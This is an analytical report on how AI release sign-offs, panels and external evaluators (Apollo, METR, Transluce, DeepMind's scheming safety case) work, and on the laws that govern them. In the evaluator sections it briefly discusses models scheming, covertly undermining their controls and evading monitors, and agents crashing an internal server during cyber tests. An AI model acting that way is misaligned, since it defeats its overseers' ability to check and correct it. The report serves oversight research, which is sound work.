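Some panels assign one member to argue against the proposal. This critic may look for problems that nobody else would, and her colleagues can't easily blame her for doing her job. But they may also discount her objections because raising them is her job, and she may drop them once she has done it. A member who really thinks the model is dangerous is more likely to persist.

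Studies of the FDA's reform offer some evidence about panel members with a different outlook. Newham and Midjord estimated that consumer representatives needed to be about 67% sure of a favourable answer before voting yes, compared with 58% for members overall. Committees with a larger share of consumer representatives also had somewhat wider discussions, though this result was only weakly significant. A company might therefore do better to appoint someone who needs to be more certain before approving a release than to ask a supporter to argue against it. The studies can't settle that comparison, because the reform didn't introduce assigned critics. If the company also uses an assigned critic, the critic should write down her own view before taking on the role.

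Rotating members can break a habit of deferring to the same colleague, but new members may defer more. Newham and Midjord estimated that 55% of temporary members took earlier votes into account, compared with 38% of regular members. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* found that members who had sat together more often covered a wider range of topics, perhaps because they felt freer to speak. A company could replace one member at a time, so that no panel consists mainly of newcomers.

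### Appointment and retaliation

If the head of product chooses the reviewers, he can choose people who usually say yes. Having someone else appoint them protects independence of interest. The FDA assembles its own committees, so manufacturers don't choose their reviewers, but many experts have worked for the industry. Ten of the 32 members at the February 2005 meeting had financial ties to drug companies. Excluding such people has a drawback, because committees with larger conflicts of interest had wider-ranging discussions, probably because those members knew the field well. A release panel could hear from these experts without giving them a vote.

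Reviewers also need protection from anyone who might punish them for objecting. The FDA rejects secret ballots because it wants to connect each opinion with the expert who holds it. Urfalino and Costa add that open votes help outsiders spot collusion between experts and companies. But secret votes are more useful when voters depend on someone who can threaten them, as employees on a release panel do. Three FDA advisers resigned in protest after the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021, according to Goizueta Business School, but an employee who did the same would lose her salary.

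Secret voting gives members of a small panel limited protection. A unanimous result reveals how everyone voted, and if members are allowed to disclose their votes, a manager can press them to do so. The company could instead send named votes to a board committee and the auditor, and give executives only the total and the reasons. Since colleagues may still guess who wrote what, the head of product should have no say over the reviewers' pay or jobs. The auditor should also check what happened to people who objected in earlier reviews.

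### The five-person panel under these rules

Suppose the invented company reviews another model, again with a 180-page report. The board's safety committee appoints the panel. The head of product answers questions but has no vote. An engineer from another division takes his place on the panel.

On Monday each member reads the whole report, which takes six hours. On Tuesday each spends four hours on transcripts from two of the report's five parts, so that every part has two named readers. Each member then spends an hour writing a first view, with a score from 1 (refuse) to 9 (release). On Wednesday the members discuss the decision for three hours, and the lead gives her recommendation last. They vote simultaneously on whether to release the model now with the planned safeguards, then spend half an hour writing their reasons.

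| Member | First score | Reason before discussion | Vote | Reason after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | 8 | All scores below their thresholds | No | Checked the biologist's point and agrees |
| Head of security | 7 | Safeguards resisted attacks | No | Relies on the biologist and the lead |
| Engineer | 7 | Little change from the last model | Yes | Doubts that more attempts would matter |
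| General counsel | 3 | High hacking score | No | Misread that score, but accepts the biologist's point |
| Outside biologist | 2 | A virology test stopped after 50 attempts, while the success rate was still rising | No | Unchanged |

An auditor can see that the biologist found the problem and the lead checked it. The head of security deferred to them and said so. The discussion corrected the general counsel's mistake, but the engineer still disagreed.

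The evaluators then run another 200 attempts. The success rate levels off at 23%, under the 25% threshold, and all five members vote for release. Someone who saw only the final vote couldn't distinguish it from a nominal panel's unanimous approval.

Before the extra test, the review takes 14.5 hours per member, or 72.5 hours in all. The nominal panel needed about eight hours in total, and the lead worked nearly all of them. But the fuller review adds only three working days to a process in which testing took two months.

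### When there is no time for a full review

When a test or release needs to stop urgently, any reviewer should be able to pause it alone, and the panel can meet before it resumes. In July 2026, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days after its agents crashed an internal server. Under this rule, at least two people would have examined the evidence and written separate views before the restart, though they might still have missed the danger.

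An urgent release is harder, such as when a company must replace a model whose safeguards attackers have broken. Each member could read only the two parts assigned to her, about 72 pages, and spend an hour on the transcripts. With ten minutes for a first view and a half-hour call, the panel could vote in a little over four hours. The written reasons can be a few sentences long.

The company should keep the separate first views and the simultaneous vote, which take minutes, and the second reader for each part. It should also record what nobody had time to examine and set a date for the full review. If the panel hasn't finished that review by then, the approval should lapse.

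## How independent are outside evaluators, and what does the law require?

A company can follow all these panel rules without letting outsiders examine its models. Outside evaluators usually gain less from a launch than employees do, but they can examine only what the company shows them. The law does little to change this. California requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors but doesn't require an audit. A European code calls for independent external tests but applies only to companies that sign it.

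### Six outsiders and a published safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Six people from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London reviewed it. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of full-time work for one person. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes only limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

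DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation. It said tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

The reviewers cited two accidents to challenge the first step. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident involved stealth, so a model with access to a similarly important system might cause severe harm through one change that its overseers accepted.

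The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital because its update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, while Knight Capital lost less than $1 billion.

The reviewers also checked the support for DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found a short, one-paragraph argument that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. They found no formal threat model or worked examples.

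The scope of the safety case was also unclear. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers supplied their own definition. They could not tell whether the argument covered only the language model or also the tools and memory that people might attach to it. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to release the model or had written it only as research. An outside review of a safety case adds little to a release decision if the decision-makers never relied on that case.

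The reviewers recommended that developers supply this missing information, their hazard analysis, and how long the argument remains valid. They want reviewers to work out for themselves how a model could cause harm, compare the result with the developer's analysis, and then search every step of the argument for reasons it might fail.

This review had good independence of judgement. Each member first read the safety case alone and listed concerns. Later, two members took separate branches of the argument and criticised each other's work. Independence of evidence was weaker, because the team had no access to unpublished hazard analysis. But DeepMind could not control who criticised its argument, because the argument was public.

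### What OpenAI's embedded evaluators will examine

Reviewers who read only a published safety case cannot see what happened during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model is too late. Companies often gave outsiders that version shortly before release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on the company's monitors and on how staff respond to warnings, which an outsider cannot test by sending questions to a finished model.

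An embedded evaluator works inside the company to get better access to this evidence. Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September 2026 Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it will assess | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods |
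| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models for six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether training rewards a model for undermining its controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI will give the team access to selected models, including versions saved during training, and to training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour.

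METR is allowed to set its own priorities within the training run. But OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed, and the two have not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitors.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the choice of evaluators but objected that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important omission for an auditor of sign-offs, because Transluce could find OpenAI's tests excellent without learning whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group read the results. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, would come closer to checking this. OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how test results inform release decisions, though the two have not finalised the details.

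The four evaluators also won't all check every claim. Apollo Research and METR both look for misbehaviour that arises in training, so their work may overlap. METR will also look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed, so it could find a weakness that Transluce overlooked, but only if the weakness appears in the one training run METR examines. Otherwise the evaluators are studying different questions, so many claims will get only one outside check.

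Even deep access is of limited use if evaluators lack the time to read what they receive. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. They spent two days on site at first and six in total after later visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

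The investigators therefore had access to the raw evidence but read much of it through AI summaries. They could still check important passages themselves. The four signatories in the invented release could have done the same but did not. Unlike the signatories, the investigators disclosed how they had worked, so readers could discount the findings accordingly.

### Which documents and employees the evaluators can reach

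Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. From early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw reasoning. They can also read selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and safety case documentation. Transluce can run some of its own tools and tests on the models, which gives it more independent evidence than reading OpenAI's results would.

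Transluce may ask for more evidence, but OpenAI decides whether to grant each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, which requests OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research works under similar restrictions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may be unable to check whether OpenAI keeps that promise, since it would have to see the withheld material to judge whether the stated reason was genuine. A third person with access to both the request and the material, such as a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), could settle such a dispute. Under Transluce's terms, disagreements can go to the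 committee.

OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. If an employee not on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. An engineer could not tell Apollo, without OpenAI knowing, that nobody had read a safety report. Many people would probably stay quiet, especially as OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration.

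A company that chooses which employees an outside assessor interviews can hide a problem without meaning to. Suppose 60 people worked on a model and three of them know that the evaluators stopped a test early. If the assessor interviews ten people chosen at random, the chance of reaching at least one of those three is 43%. With 20 interviews, it is 71%. If the company instead offers the ten most senior people, and the three are junior engineers, the chance is zero. A company unwilling to open every conversation to outsiders could at least let them draw some names at random.

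Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. This protects readers from gossip and honest mistakes. But for some facts, such as whether a reviewer felt pressure to approve, there may be no evidence beyond what employees say. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may publish that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

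### Who controls what the evaluators publish

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI will see it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That phrase could cover almost anything an embedded evaluator sees. Transluce also cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use, which are the models outsiders have the fewest other ways to examine.

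The SSC will receive the full, unredacted findings. Its members would then have an account of OpenAI's alignment tests from people who do not work for the company's executives, which could improve the committee's oversight if members read it and act on it.

Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Readers could therefore see a conclusion without being able to inspect the evidence for it. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its case, a right it calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential to the pilot.

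These terms are better than some of OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explained that the company reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The post included contract excerpts, one of which made the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor under that clause could not freely have told readers what it had agreed to.

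It is reasonable for a company to check findings for accuracy before publication, since outsiders make mistakes. But requiring the company's approval gives it more power than letting it point out errors, because it can hold up publication without having to persuade the evaluator. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix findings before publication. This is normal practice for a security hole that attackers could use. But if an evaluator finds that executives ignored a warning, there is nothing to patch, and a delay would mainly help the company.

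Other companies besides OpenAI also control disclosure. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could include in the public report.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

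Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics regard the November terms as a retreat. Tomek Korbak, one of the three fired researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", Boise State Public Radio reports. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

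Both men may resent the company that fired them, and Mother Jones, which made similar criticisms, disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. But Transluce, which has agreed to work under these terms and has less reason to attack them, wrote that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. This leaves little doubt that OpenAI has so far not kept its promise.

OpenAI defends this as only a start. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims. The company also points out that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet.

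One argument for some limits on evaluators' access is security, because a spy could bribe or hack any additional person who can copy a model's weights or read its training code. This argument is much weaker for minutes of a safety meeting than for model weights. METR's own proposal asked only for roughly the access that an employee studying similar questions would have, including training code. A company could adopt that standard and still keep evaluators away from unrelated trade secrets.

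The dispute continued in December, when EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". The brief article does not identify any access that OpenAI withdrew after November, so Apollo may have been objecting to the original terms. If Apollo reaches no conclusion, OpenAI should not count the assessment as a second judgement that its models are safe.

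Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI did and promised more than OpenAI has delivered. But in November, TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reported that OpenAI appeared to be the first company to put embedded evaluation into practice. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later described further steps the company had taken on its own. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's published risk reports before the pledge. Reviewing a finished report gives outsiders less evidence than working alongside the staff who produced it, so the value of Anthropic's programme will depend on the same terms that are now in dispute at OpenAI.

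### Who pays the evaluators and who chooses them

An evaluator that depends on a company's money may hesitate to criticise it. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, and some declined. OpenAI said that no payment ever depended on the results.

Being unpaid removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still worry about losing future access. Transluce hopes for a broader assessment in 2027 and could lose that chance if the pilot goes badly. OpenAI could reduce that pressure by committing to a second assessment, whatever the first one found.

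Goodfire's position is the most commercial. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the offer down, according to a report in The Information relayed by Zvi Mowshowitz. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that a company might buy has an unusual stake in staying on good terms with that company. Mowshowitz thinks the project looks much like contract work, since the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to debug models. Such work may make models safer, but it is poor evidence that someone independent has checked them.

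OpenAI also chose the four organisations and must approve the Transluce employees who work on site. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable, but a company could use it to exclude a persistent critic. Nobody outside would know unless the evaluator could report how many candidates the company had rejected and why.

Apollo's past work with OpenAI raises a different concern, because the two have jointly tested OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming. If Apollo assesses a safeguard it helped to develop or refine, it would be reviewing its own work. This doesn't disqualify it from the rest of the assessment, and a team that already knows how the models behave may find problems that a newcomer would miss.

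Independence of judgement is harder to assess from these contracts. Transluce will read OpenAI's safety case documentation along with the raw material, so it may learn the company's conclusion before forming its own. Without needing extra access or permission, it could follow the DeepMind reviewers' example and have each team member examine transcripts and write down concerns before opening OpenAI's analysis.

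### A proposal for professional AI auditors

Every contract described so far was negotiated privately. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed replacing such arrangements with a profession of AI auditors who work to common standards. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

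Financial auditing has no good solution to this problem either, since companies normally pay for their own audits. Every developer could instead pay into a common fund that an independent body uses to hire the auditors. A company could not then reward a favourable report with more work, though large contributors might still try to influence the fund.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions, so auditors could examine sign-offs as well as models. They describe four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 is the best current practice. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors get more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements.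 At level 4, the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

A level 1 audit could easily miss a panel that reviewed the model in name only, because the company might just tell the auditor that five people had reviewed it. A level 2 audit would be more likely to catch this if the non-public information included access logs, drafts and interviews, which could show, without new technology, that four of the five never opened the report.

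The proposal would also let companies correct factual errors in the report without influencing its conclusions. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the unredacted report. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would hold audit firms to standards subject to final government approval and could withdraw accreditation for bad work.

The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if governments adopted it. Contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim, and people who have negotiated for access know better than most where companies resist. Still, the possible benefit to their organizations is a good reason to have someone else approve the final standards.

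A more modest standard, AEF-1, is already in use. The AI Evaluator Forum published it to set minimum operating conditions for evaluations, and Transluce will document its working conditions according to it. If every evaluator reported in the same form, readers could compare METR's access at one company with Transluce's at another. A public register of each evaluator's shares in AI companies, other paid work for them and recent jobs there would also help readers. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but a common register would make those disclosures easier to check.

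### European and American rules

Under any of these voluntary arrangements, a company could still end its programme. The law could in principle require outside review and protect reviewers inside the company, but so far it has mostly required companies to publish safety plans and follow them.

| Rules | Do they bind? | Outside review | Internal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but one way to show compliance with binding duties | Independent external tests, with exceptions | Board-level oversight and internal assurance |
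| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Developers disclose their use of third parties; no required audit | Developers describe how they review risks before deployment |
| White House accord | No; companies signed in September 2026 | An external auditor | Internal controls and a board committee |

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce serious risks. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. A company can show how it complies by signing the code of practice or by other means.

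Signatories to the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. The two main exceptions are when a company's model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception could become important, since few people outside the companies can evaluate the leading models.

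The same chapter goes further than most rules in setting out how a company should organize its internal oversight. Signatories should assign oversight of serious risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and make someone, such as the head of internal audit, responsible for checking that the company's risk processes work. This separates the people who check the process from those who run it. However, the chapter does not require the individual approvers of a release to read the evidence themselves or form their views separately, so a company could follow the code and still have a nominal panel.

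California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and how they review those assessments when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, though they could presumably meet this duty by disclosing that none were.

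Two other parts of SB 53 could help an honest reviewer more. The act protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks from retaliation if they tell the authorities, or a superior with power to act, about a specific and substantial danger. Members of a release panel would often be covered. The act also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company's framework promised review by five people, and the company said this had happened when only one person had read the report, California's attorney general might have a case.

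New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it relies mainly on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

The White House accord has the broadest scope, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding". He signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

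ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cites the accord in support of its embedded assessments and says it has committed to independent assessments of its safety controls. It could plausibly meet that commitment with a few short pilots. Altman's promise of employee-like access was much more demanding, but nobody can enforce either commitment.

### Government testers

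Public agencies can also test models, and their staff don't depend on an AI company for their salaries. OpenAI works with both the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

But a government may have its own interest in the result. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose work includes promoting American industry. The department gave the centre its present name in June 2025 and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That task gives the centre a reason to prefer findings that make American models look safe. Its staff also answer to political appointees, who may want a particular launch to go ahead or a particular company to look bad.

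CAISI tests unreleased models under agreements with the companies that make them, so it can face the same limits on evidence as a private evaluator. An auditor who relies on its findings should ask which models and records it saw, whether its staff could publish a result that the company or the White House disliked, and who received the findings before they were final.
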